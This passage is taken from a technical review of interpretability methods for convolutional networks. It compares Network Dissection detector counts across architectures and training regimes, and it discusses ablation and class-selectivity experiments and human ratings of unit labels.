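*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) scores 512 learned directions in a ResNet-18 instead of single units. Of these directions, 407 (79%) were detectors, but they matched only 269 different concepts, which is 53% of the number of directions. The concepts comprised 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures, 11 parts, 4 materials and 1 colour. Leaving out scenes and textures, as *Net2Vec* did, would reduce the count to 82.

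### Architectures

Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by count, from highest to lowest: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. By ratio, VGG came first.

ResNet-152 had more unique detectors than VGG-16, but fewer than four times as many, since it has four times as many units and a lower ratio of unique detectors to units. ResNet is therefore the better choice for a layer that covers many concepts, although a unit picked at random is more likely to add a concept to the list if it comes from VGG.

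Zhou and colleagues prefer the count because it reflects how diverse the concepts are. They also conclude that deeper architectures seem more interpretable. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the deeper networks also differ in width and layer structure.

Neither summary measures how good the matches are. In ResNet-152, the number of detectors for an object was almost unrelated to their average IoU (r = 0.08). Some units matched their concepts very well by the method's standards, including bus and airplane detectors in ResNet and DenseNet with an IoU above 0.25.

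### Scenes against objects as training data

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. The project page by Bau and colleagues ranks the training sets as Places365, then Places205, then ImageNet. Neither the amount of data nor the number of categories explains this order. Places365 ranks above Places205 although it has fewer images (1.6 million compared with 2.4 million), and ImageNet ranks last although it has the most categories (1,000).

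Bau and colleagues suggest that networks trained to recognise scenes develop more object detectors because a scene consists of several objects. Detecting beds, lamps and pillows, for example, helps a network recognise bedrooms.

Part of the gap may come from Broden, however, because it has only one label for "dog", while ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which labels units by comparing their top images with text descriptions, assigned the label "dog" to 146 of the 2,048 units in the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Even if those units detect different breeds, a count of unique detectors treats them as one concept.

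Fine-tuning is a more controlled test because it changes the training data but keeps the architecture the same. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, and the number of unique object detectors first fell and then kept rising. When they fine-tuned a Places365-trained network on ImageNet, the number slowly fell. The training data therefore affect the count, but this test also uses Broden and cannot rule out a bias in Broden's vocabulary.

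About half of the 256 units kept their concept through fine-tuning, 139 when the network moved from ImageNet to Places365 and 135 in the other direction. The rest often switched to a concept that looked similar. For example, one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed in the move to Places365, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other 8 showed no clear pattern.

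### Training with and without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from an image, predicting the order of video frames or colouring black-and-white photographs. Zhou and colleagues scored 12 such networks. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant, so differences in width had little effect on the scores.

These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. The exceptions made sense given the task. A network that learned to predict a video's sound had some object detectors, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises. The puzzle network had detectors for heads.

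The colourisation network had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that units come to represent the concepts a task requires, but colouring photographs does require working out which colours belong where. A simpler explanation is that the network's input is greyscale, so a unit could respond to red only by recognising things that tend to be red.

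Object detectors can also emerge without hand-assigned categories. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to caption photographs, using five human-written captions per image, and many object detectors emerged in its last convolutional layer. However, captions are still a form of human labelling, and they name objects.

### Networks with nearly equal accuracy

The most informative comparisons change one training condition and leave the architecture alone. The layer then has the same number of units in each network, so count and ratio give the same ranking. Bau and colleagues did this with an AlexNet trained on Places205:

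| Version | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats from new random weights | About 50.0% | Similar numbers in all three |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

The score varied little across the repeats, so chance differences in starting weights are unlikely to explain the large drop with batch normalisation, even though the drop comes from a single network.

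Two networks with the same architecture and training data, both trained in an ordinary way, differed by half a percentage point in accuracy but substantially in interpretability, and the more accurate network was less interpretable. The rotation experiment could not provide this evidence.

Dropout sets a random share of units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. The standard AlexNet applies it only to the fully connected layers after conv5. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added it to conv5 and dropped half of the channels in each training batch. Accuracy fell by 2%, and the number of interpretable units fell sharply. A likely reason is that a concept stored in one unit would be missing half of the time, which encourages the network to spread it over several.

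Networks at different stages of training are also hard to compare fairly. Object and part detectors in the Places205 network began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the data, while the full baseline ran for 300,000 steps. A network whose training stopped early could therefore score low on interpretability because its detectors had not yet formed.

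### Widening a layer

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more units lead to more concepts. They widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units, removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, and connected the average of each unit's activation map directly to the classes. This network's accuracy on Places365 was about 0.5 points below the standard AlexNet's, but its conv5 had many more unique detectors. In a second version, they also tripled the width of conv2 through conv4. Accuracy was then about 0.5 points above the standard network's, and those layers also had more unique detectors.

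Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. If the count of concepts stays the same between 768 and 2,048 units, the ratio of concepts to units drops by 62%, so the two measures would give different impressions of the same change. To explain the plateau, Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognise scenes.

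The wider network also lacks the fully connected layers, so each conv5 unit contributes directly to the class scores, which might itself encourage units with a clear meaning. Testing a network without those layers but with the original 256 conv5 units would separate this effect from that of width. Scoring a randomly rotated copy of each layer would also help, since 768 random directions have three times as many chances to match a concept as 256 do.

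### Why batch normalisation might reduce the count

Bau and colleagues' intuition for the batch normalisation result is that the technique "whitens" the activations, which removes differences in scale and lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. Its effect would then be similar to that of their artificial rotation.

But batch normalisation does not whiten in the full sense. As *Enhancing Neural Network Representations with Prior Knowledge-Based Normalization* (2024) describes, it computes a separate mean and standard deviation for every channel. If channel c has mean μ and variance σ² over a batch of images, each activation x becomes

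γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned separately for each channel and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. No other channel appears in the formula, so the operation cannot mix them.

Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 4 and 1. After a 45° rotation, both new units have a variance of 2.5, and their correlation is 0.6. Batch normalisation divides both by √2.5 and leaves the correlation at 0.6. Whitening would remove the correlation because it also uses the covariance between the units.

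*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) also describes batch normalisation as estimating only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. It argues that training may explore rotated representations anyway, because the weights around a layer can rotate. That gives the intuition some support, but the weights can rotate with or without batch normalisation, and the activation function restricts this in both cases. Since batch normalisation treats each unit separately, one would normally expect it to make the unit axes more special. The exception is a layer whose units are already uncorrelated. Equalising their variances then makes the variance the same in every direction, so it no longer distinguishes the axes.

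The rescaling in batch normalisation does not alone lower the score, because a unit's active area does not depend on its scale or offset. Batch normalisation must therefore change what the units learn.

Evidence from other networks also suggests that batch normalisation doesn't let the axes rotate freely. Khosla and Williams found units that matched across random starts in networks that included ResNet-20s, which use batch normalisation. The match weakened steadily as they rotated the axes of one of the two networks being compared. If the axes drifted freely, rotation should have made no difference.

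ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalisation throughout, and they have the highest detector counts. Batch normalisation therefore doesn't always destroy interpretability, but it may still reduce it, since these networks might have had more detectors without it. VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation in its original form, has the highest ratio.

Later studies support the finding that batch normalisation reduces the number of detectors more than they support rotation of the axes as the explanation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, using four networks of each kind. Units in the networks with batch normalisation were much less selective for a single class, but each carried more information about the classes overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues likewise found that adding batch normalisation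 to AlexNet reduced the class-specific information in single units, at similar accuracy. Units that respond to several classes may match no single concept well, so the number of detectors could fall without any rotation of the axes.

The newer SemanticLens study uses a different measure, clarity, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit most. Similarity is computed with DINOv2, a large self-supervised vision model. The networks learned 26 ImageNet classes, and dropout removed 40% of the units at a time.

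| Network | Batch normalisation | Clarity without dropout | Clarity with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | No | 41.8% | 47.1% |
| VGG-13 | Yes | 35.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 47.1% | 47.9% |

In VGG-13, batch normalisation lowered clarity by about 6 points, and the gap was slightly larger after 400 passes through the data than after 100. Both ResNets still scored higher than either VGG-13 without dropout, which fits the 2017 pattern. But the gap in VGG-13 disappeared when training did not use random cropping and flipping of the images, with clarity at 34.3% without batch normalisation and 35.6% with it. The effect apparently depends on other training choices. Clarity also does not account for where in the image a concept appears or whether it has a name, so these results do not directly replicate the drop in detectors.

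Researchers could test the rotation explanation directly by running Doumanoglou and colleagues' search on two AlexNets, one with batch normalisation and one without. If batch normalisation only rotates the axes, the concepts still lie along other perpendicular directions, and a suitable rotation would recover the lost detectors and close the gap between the two networks.

### Detectors and accuracy on new tasks

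These pairs suggest that the number of detectors and accuracy can vary separately, but across a wider range of networks they tend to rise together. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed features from each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors generally had higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same correlation on three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects.

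The networks formed two clusters, with supervised networks high on both measures and self-supervised networks low on both. A gap like this can produce a strong correlation by itself. For example, if two equally large groups have averages four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, the overall correlation is 0.8 even when detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each group. The correlation within each cluster would be more useful.

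Network size also affects both interpretability and accuracy. Nearly all the self-supervised networks were AlexNets, while the supervised ones included much wider and deeper networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* raises the objection that a larger network would have more concept detectors even if the share of such units were constant. A wider layer also gives the linear classifier more input values.

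Networks with more unique object detectors tended to recognise actions more accurately, but the most accurate network was an exception. ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet had fewer of these detectors than ResNet-152 trained on Places365, yet its accuracy was higher. It was also the best on some object-centred data. Bau and colleagues suggest that the concepts must suit the task as well as be numerous. More generally, training on Places gave better features for the scene datasets, and training on ImageNet gave better features for the object dataset.

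A correlation between interpretability and accuracy across networks is consistent with the rotation result. The number of unique detectors depends on how many concepts a layer represents and on what share of them line up with single units. Rotation changes only that share, which does not affect a linear classifier's accuracy on a new task. Networks can also differ in how many concepts they represent, and accuracy depends on that number.

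Suppose network A represents 200 concepts and network B represents 100, and in each network, 40% of the concepts line up with single units. A then has 80 unique detectors and B has 40, and A is probably also more accurate on new tasks. If rotating A's layer removes 80% of its detectors, as it did in AlexNet, A is left with 16, fewer than B, but its accuracy is unchanged.

Training on a richer task probably increases the number of concepts a layer represents, which would raise both the interpretability and accuracy scores. Rotation changes only how concepts line up with units, and batch normalisation may do something similar. To tell these two effects apart, researchers could train a linear probe for every Broden concept and report its accuracy next to the number of detectors. If the probes do equally well on two layers but the number of detectors differs, the layers differ mainly in how concepts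 line up with units.

None of these correlations shows that detectors make networks more accurate. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by training networks to increase or decrease the class selectivity of their units.

### Newer comparisons

The SemanticLens study also compares networks by the categories of their labels. It contrasts two ResNet-50s, one trained longer and more thoroughly than the other. The better-trained network's last layer had a larger share of units for high-level concepts, such as animals, and a smaller share for animal parts. For example, the other, older network had a unit for mop-like textures that it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The better-trained network had a unit specific to the Komondor. VGG-16 also had a larger share of units for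 high-level concepts than the smaller VGG-13.

This adds information that a total lacks, because two networks with equal counts could detect very different kinds of concept. But more specific units can lower a Network Dissection score, because Broden has no labels for individual breeds.

Labels can also be unstable in recent architectures, as Yan and colleagues found for ConvNeXt-Base. Before ranking such networks by their number of concepts, researchers would need to repeat the scoring on several image sets and report how much the count varies.

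Other recent work compares whole representations instead of units. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, 2022) groups similar activation vectors into clusters and measures how well labelled concepts predict an image's cluster. This reverses the usual probe and can also find combinations of concepts, such as "red apple". The method ranks self-supervised networks differently than linear probes do, so interpretability and discriminative power can diverge even when interpretability is measured on whole representations. Colin and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between accuracy and human interpretability across six vision transformers.

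*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests how accurately networks recognise synthetic concepts after training on few examples. The table shows its average results across eight concepts, each with 100 positive and 100 negative examples.

| Network | How it learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-L | Filling in hidden image regions, then labels | 90% |
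| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | Matching different views of an image | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP 2) | Images with text | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | Filling in hidden image regions | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | Labels | 67% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | Filling in hidden image regions only | 54% |

The two versions of ConvNeXt V2-L have the same architecture, but the one trained without labels did little better than guessing. The gap between them resembles the one between supervised and self-supervised networks in 2017. But DINO also learned without labels and did almost as well as the best network, so the kind of self-supervision matters a lot. These scores come from the whole representation, not from single units.

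## Whether concept-aligned units make a network more accurate

A unit's IoU depends only on its activations and on the regions that people marked in the images. If someone set every weight leading out of a lamp unit to zero, the unit would keep its IoU and label but could no longer affect any prediction. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit and see what happens to the output.

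### Freiesleben's objections

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present (coactivation), and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). Network Dissection tests only coactivation. Freiesleben finds even that evidence weak, because the best units shown reach an IoU of only about 0.3 and the cut-off for a match is 0.04.

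The activation threshold alone limits the IoU for large concepts, and a unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, one unit of a VGG-16 trained on scenes had an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes. On ImageNet photographs, which were not in the training data, a cut-off on that unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

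Freiesleben also objects that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, even in ResNet, the architecture with the most unique detectors. Bau and colleagues published the ResNet count as a bar in a chart, without a number. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the 2020 study gives exact counts:

| Category | Concepts tested | Concepts matched by a unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 335 | 51 | 15% |
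| Parts | 1,452 | 22 | 1.5% |
| Materials | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Colours | 11 | 8 | 73% |

In total, 93 concepts, or about 5%, have a matching unit. But 1,340 of the parts are the top, bottom, left and right halves of the 335 objects. Without these, the share would be at most 19%. Freiesleben is therefore right that most concepts have no matching unit, and even a quarter would overstate the share for VGG-16.

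However, some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the method gives each unit only one label. The 512 units in this layer could match at most 28% of the concepts, and the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 could match at most 21% of the concepts in Broden. The network may also spread a concept over several units, or not represent it at all because scene recognition doesn't require it. The counts are good evidence that networks don't store every human concept in its own unit, but they don't measure whether a network uses the units that do match. Functional role is therefore the more serious objection.

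### Silencing a unit

Researchers test a unit's functional role by ablation. They set its output to zero at every position in every image and measure how much accuracy the network loses on test images. They do not retrain the network before measuring, because the other units could then learn to compensate for the missing one.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* used ablation to test whether units that favour one class matter more than others. It measures a unit's class selectivity as

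(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Selective units were no more important than less selective ones. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Silencing selective units did not do more damage in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet either. The study concludes that highly selective units may be harmful.

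It also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. Among 200 CNNs with the same architecture, the five that generalised best kept more of their accuracy as units were removed than the five that generalised worst. This is not necessarily evidence against concept-aligned units, because a network with several units for each concept would also lose little accuracy when one is removed.

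Class selectivity also differs from alignment with a labelled concept. Suppose a unit in a scene network outlines windows perfectly, and half of the scene classes contain windows. If its average activation is 1 for those classes and 0 for the others, its class selectivity is only (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33. A unit that responds to a single dog breed in ImageNet has a selectivity near 1 but may match no concept in Broden, which has one label for all dogs. The study notes that its results may not hold for units selective for features rather than classes.

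### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of one class

In their ablation study, Zhou and colleagues silenced an AlexNet conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy on 365 scene classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

Both results are correct. Each class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average over all classes. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes therefore lowers it by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that. Removing any single unit in the convolutional layers tested lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But for more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by over 10 points, and for one unit the drop was 50 points.

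The worst-affected class would lose some accuracy by chance alone. If silencing a unit changed the result for 10 of the 200 test images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst of 365 classes would typically lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing a unit with removing a random direction, which they did by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. In AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a unit hurt the worst-affected class more, so the units are specialised.

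Zhou and colleagues also found that removing units with a higher IoU caused less loss of overall accuracy but more loss in the worst-affected class. IoU was less strongly related to this worst-class loss than class selectivity was, which they attribute to concept-aligned units contributing to many classes.

They then tried to predict which class would suffer most from losing a given unit. They fitted a simple classifier to the units of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 conv5 units of two others. The classifier was right for 38.7% of the units when given each unit's IoU with every concept, and for 38.1% when given class selectivity instead. The two measures did about equally well, with a difference of only three units, and both did far better than guessing among 365 classes. This result is some of the best evidence that a unit's match with concepts reflects what the unit does in a classifier.

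Freiesleben discusses this study but finds the effects too small, citing an average loss of about 8% in class accuracy. He also notes that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", and expects that removing all of them would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes. But if many units share a concept, removing one at a time should have only a small effect. The losses were much larger when Zhou and colleagues removed several units together. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

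### Removing the units most important to a scene

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tests groups of units more rigorously. For each scene class, Bau and colleagues measured how accurately VGG-16 told that class from all others, with guessing at 50%. Using training images, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much this accuracy fell when each unit was removed alone. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on separate validation images, so that chance effects in the ranking could not inflate the result.

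The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of removing larger groups.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other classes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

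Twenty units are therefore nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and without them the network does little better than guessing. The same pattern holds across classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Overall accuracy again reflects little of this damage, because losing one class completely would lower it by at most 0.27 points. The 0.7-point drop in the table therefore means that the network got worse at other classes too, perhaps ones that also involve snow or mountains.

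Adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to mislead a network, affect the same units. When such changes made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the false one.

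These experiments selected units by their importance, not by their IoU, so they show that each class depends on a small number of units, but not that those units matter because they match concepts. However, the study reports that units among the top four for many classes tend to have higher IoUs than units that are important for one class or none. Another useful test would be to remove the 20 most important directions of a rotated layer and measure how much accuracy falls.

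The study's closest test of Freiesleben's two conditions used a network that generates pictures of churches. Here the researchers did select units by IoU. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees eliminated 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures, while other objects such as buildings stayed the same. Those units both coincided with trees and helped produce them. But a generator doesn't classify anything, so this doesn't show that such units improve accuracy.

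### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop specialised units in the first place. The later layers learned to work with every unit present, so removing one can cause damage even if a network trained without it would have done just as well. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by changing the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

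A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers the units in every convolutional layer but excludes the output layer, which has to be selective. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Lowered from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
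| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Lowered from 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Raised, with α = 5 | Falls to about 25% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Falls by about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Falls by 0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Falls by about 1 point |

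Ordinary training apparently gives these networks more class selectivity than they need. Lowering it was harmless or useful over a wide range, but raising it reduced accuracy in ResNet-18 even at the weakest setting tested. Researchers constructed the rotated layers, whereas these networks became accurate through training while a penalty kept their class selectivity low.

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its layers, so that combinations of units are selective instead of single units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. Even the best ones became less selective as the penalty increased, so selectivity had not merely moved from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best weighted sums remained about equally selective whatever the penalty, so the penalty may have acted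 partly like a rotation there. These layers usually also have the most object detectors.

Leavitt and Morcos did not measure alignment with labelled concepts, so it is unclear whether the penalty also reduced the number of concept detectors. Units like the window detector, which respond to images from many classes, could probably remain despite the penalty. Scoring the trained networks with Network Dissection would show whether the number of concept detectors fell.

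Class selectivity may affect more than accuracy on ordinary test images. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which lower class selectivity made networks more robust to naturally occurring image corruption. Freiesleben reports that, in the same follow-up, higher selectivity can make networks more robust to some adversarial attacks.

### Training units to detect object parts

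Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained units to respond to a single object part, such as an animal's head. This is closer to alignment with a concept than class selectivity is. Their method adds a loss for each unit in the top convolutional layers and needs no labels for parts:

1. For an activation map with n by n positions, define n² positive templates, one for each position. Each template is highest at its own position and falls with distance until it becomes negative. On a 14 by 14 map, it crosses zero between three and four steps from the peak. Also define one template that is negative everywhere.
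2. Assign the unit to the category whose images activate it most.
3. For images in that category, push the unit's map towards the positive template centred on its strongest activation. For all other images, push it towards the negative template, so that the unit stays silent.
4. Multiply each map by the positive template at its peak and set negative values to zero. This removes activity far from the peak before the next layer receives the map.

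The loss is the negative mutual information between the maps and the templates, so it is low when each map clearly fits one template. If a unit responds to both the head and the legs of a cat, its map has two peaks and fits no template well.

Zhang and colleagues measured the result with an adapted version of Network Dissection. They counted a unit as matching a part in an image if the IoU exceeded 0.2, then calculated the share of images containing the part in which the unit matched it. A unit's score is its highest share for any part. The table gives the average scores and the accuracies on photographs of six kinds of animal.

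| Task | Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, with filter loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise one animal | AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| Recognise one animal | VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Recognise one animal | VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| Recognise one animal | VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
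| Tell six animals apart | VGG-M | 0.502 | 0.734 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| Tell six animals apart | VGG-S | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| Tell six animals apart | VGG-16 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 91.6% |

The average part score rose in every network. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points on recognising one animal but rose by 1.9 to 8.0 points on telling six apart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving units a clear meaning early in training makes the rest of the learning easier. Another possible reason is that the filter loss assigns each unit a category to respond to, which helps the network tell categories apart but adds little when there is only one to recognise.

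The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the networks with the filter loss, and apparently not to the ordinary ones, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the extra layer. They also calculated the part scores after the masking in step 4, which removes activity far from the peak regardless of what the unit has learned, so some of the improvement in those scores may come from the masking. Testing ordinary networks with the same extra layer and masking would show how much the loss contributes.

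*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the method, states that a learned part may have no name, for example the joint between two parts. So a unit can satisfy the loss without matching any labelled concept. The method also assumes that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes need separate units. This assumption suits six animal categories better than hundreds of scene categories. In the Places networks, one unit that detects beds helps to recognise both bedrooms and youth hostels, and forcing it to serve only one class would probably waste units.

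The filter loss rewards units for responding to a single category, as did the objective Leavitt and Morcos used to raise class selectivity. Accuracy fell in their experiments, but accuracy on six animals rose with the filter loss. The choice of layers is unlikely to explain the difference, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their objective only to the last three layers. The extra layer, the small number of categories or the requirement to respond in one place might explain it, but no experiment here separates their effects.

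### When alignment helps and when it costs accuracy

The rotated layers showed that a network can be accurate without concept-aligned units, and concept whitening showed that aligning a few axes reduces accuracy only slightly. Alignment would help most if the next step uses one unit at a time, as a decision tree does.

Alignment is most likely to reduce accuracy when the training objective limits how much classes can share units. Requiring each unit to serve one class prevents the network from reusing a bed or wheel detector across classes, which may be part of the reason that higher class selectivity reduced accuracy so much. Rewarding units for matching concepts that many classes share might avoid this loss. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical networks with a reward or a penalty for IoU with Broden's concepts, and compare their accuracy overall and class by class.

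## Checking the scores against human observers

People outlined most of the concepts in Broden, but Network Dissection assigns a unit its label without anyone looking at the images that activate it. A unit can pass the 0.04 cut-off even when most of its active area lies outside the concept, so its label might not match what a person would see in those images. Zhou and colleagues tested the labels with human observers, using units from all five convolutional layers of AlexNet.

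### How raters judged the labels

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used phrases that people had written for the same units. Three people described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and stated how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. Raters then checked these descriptions, and the comparison included only units whose descriptions they judged valid.

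Raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with a unit's patches highlighted, together with a word or short phrase. They voted on whether the word or phrase described most of the patches. Human-written phrases and Network Dissection labels appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Votes in favour of human-written phrases | Votes in favour of Network Dissection labels |
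|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels work best in conv5, the last convolutional layer, which is reassuring because most comparisons of networks use that layer. Even there, human observers approved of the labels 20 points less often than they approved of human-written phrases. The comparison also leaves out the 62 conv5 units without a valid human description, so it doesn't show whether Network Dissection assigns misleading labels to units that people cannot interpret.

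### Why the labels fit worse in early layers

Of the 57 conv1 units in the comparison, 55 were colour or texture units. Texture labels got only 26% approval in conv1 and 39% in conv5. People also had some trouble describing textures. In conv1, their own phrases got 68% approval for texture units, compared with 92% for colour units.

The large share of colours and textures explains only part of the gap between conv1 and conv5. If conv5 had the same mix of concept types as conv1 but kept its own approval rate for each type, its labels would get about 58% approval instead of 71%, which is still 21 points above conv1.

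The rest may come from Broden's vocabulary. A conv1 unit covers only a small patch of the image, so it may respond to an edge at a certain angle or to a boundary between two colours. Broden has no labels for these, so the best available label may be something that often contains the pattern. Zhou and colleagues show a conv4 unit that Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk" and people called "horizontal lines".

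Ratings of CLIP-Dissect, which can choose labels from a much larger vocabulary, fit this explanation. Oikarinen and Weng asked three raters per unit how well its label matched the ten images that activated it most. They tested up to 200 units from each of five layers in two ResNets. Labels for units in very early and very late layers got the best ratings. Early units therefore don't seem hard to describe in general, though the networks and the rating scale differed from those in the AlexNet study.

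### Rating a label on more than the strongest images

Both studies showed raters only the images that activate a unit most, so they measured only recall and could not detect labels that are too broad. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead used raters to help estimate the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept across all images.

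Having three people rate each image would cost about $600 for a single unit and description. Raters also make mistakes, and in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard" they were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard, such a rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways:

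- **Choosing informative images.** They preferred images that should affect the correlation most, judging by the unit's activation and a vision-language model's guess about the concept. They then reweighted the results to correct for this selection. This required about 30 times fewer ratings than choosing images at random.
- **Weighing the votes.** They combined the votes on each image using Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is. If 1% of images contain the concept, two "yes" votes out of three make it only 6% likely to be present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three "yes" votes raise the probability to 75%. This reduced the number of ratings by another factor of about 5.

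Together, these steps lowered the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions came from a method that represents a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This suggests that one concept is often not enough to describe a unit's responses across all images.

### Picking the image that activates a unit

All of these ratings judge a label, so a poor result can mean that the unit is hard to understand or that the label is wrong. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised a test that needs no labels. It works as follows:

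1. On one side of the screen, a viewer sees nine images that activate a unit strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it weakly.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range of activations.
3. The viewer picks the one that they think activates the unit strongly, and says how confident they are.

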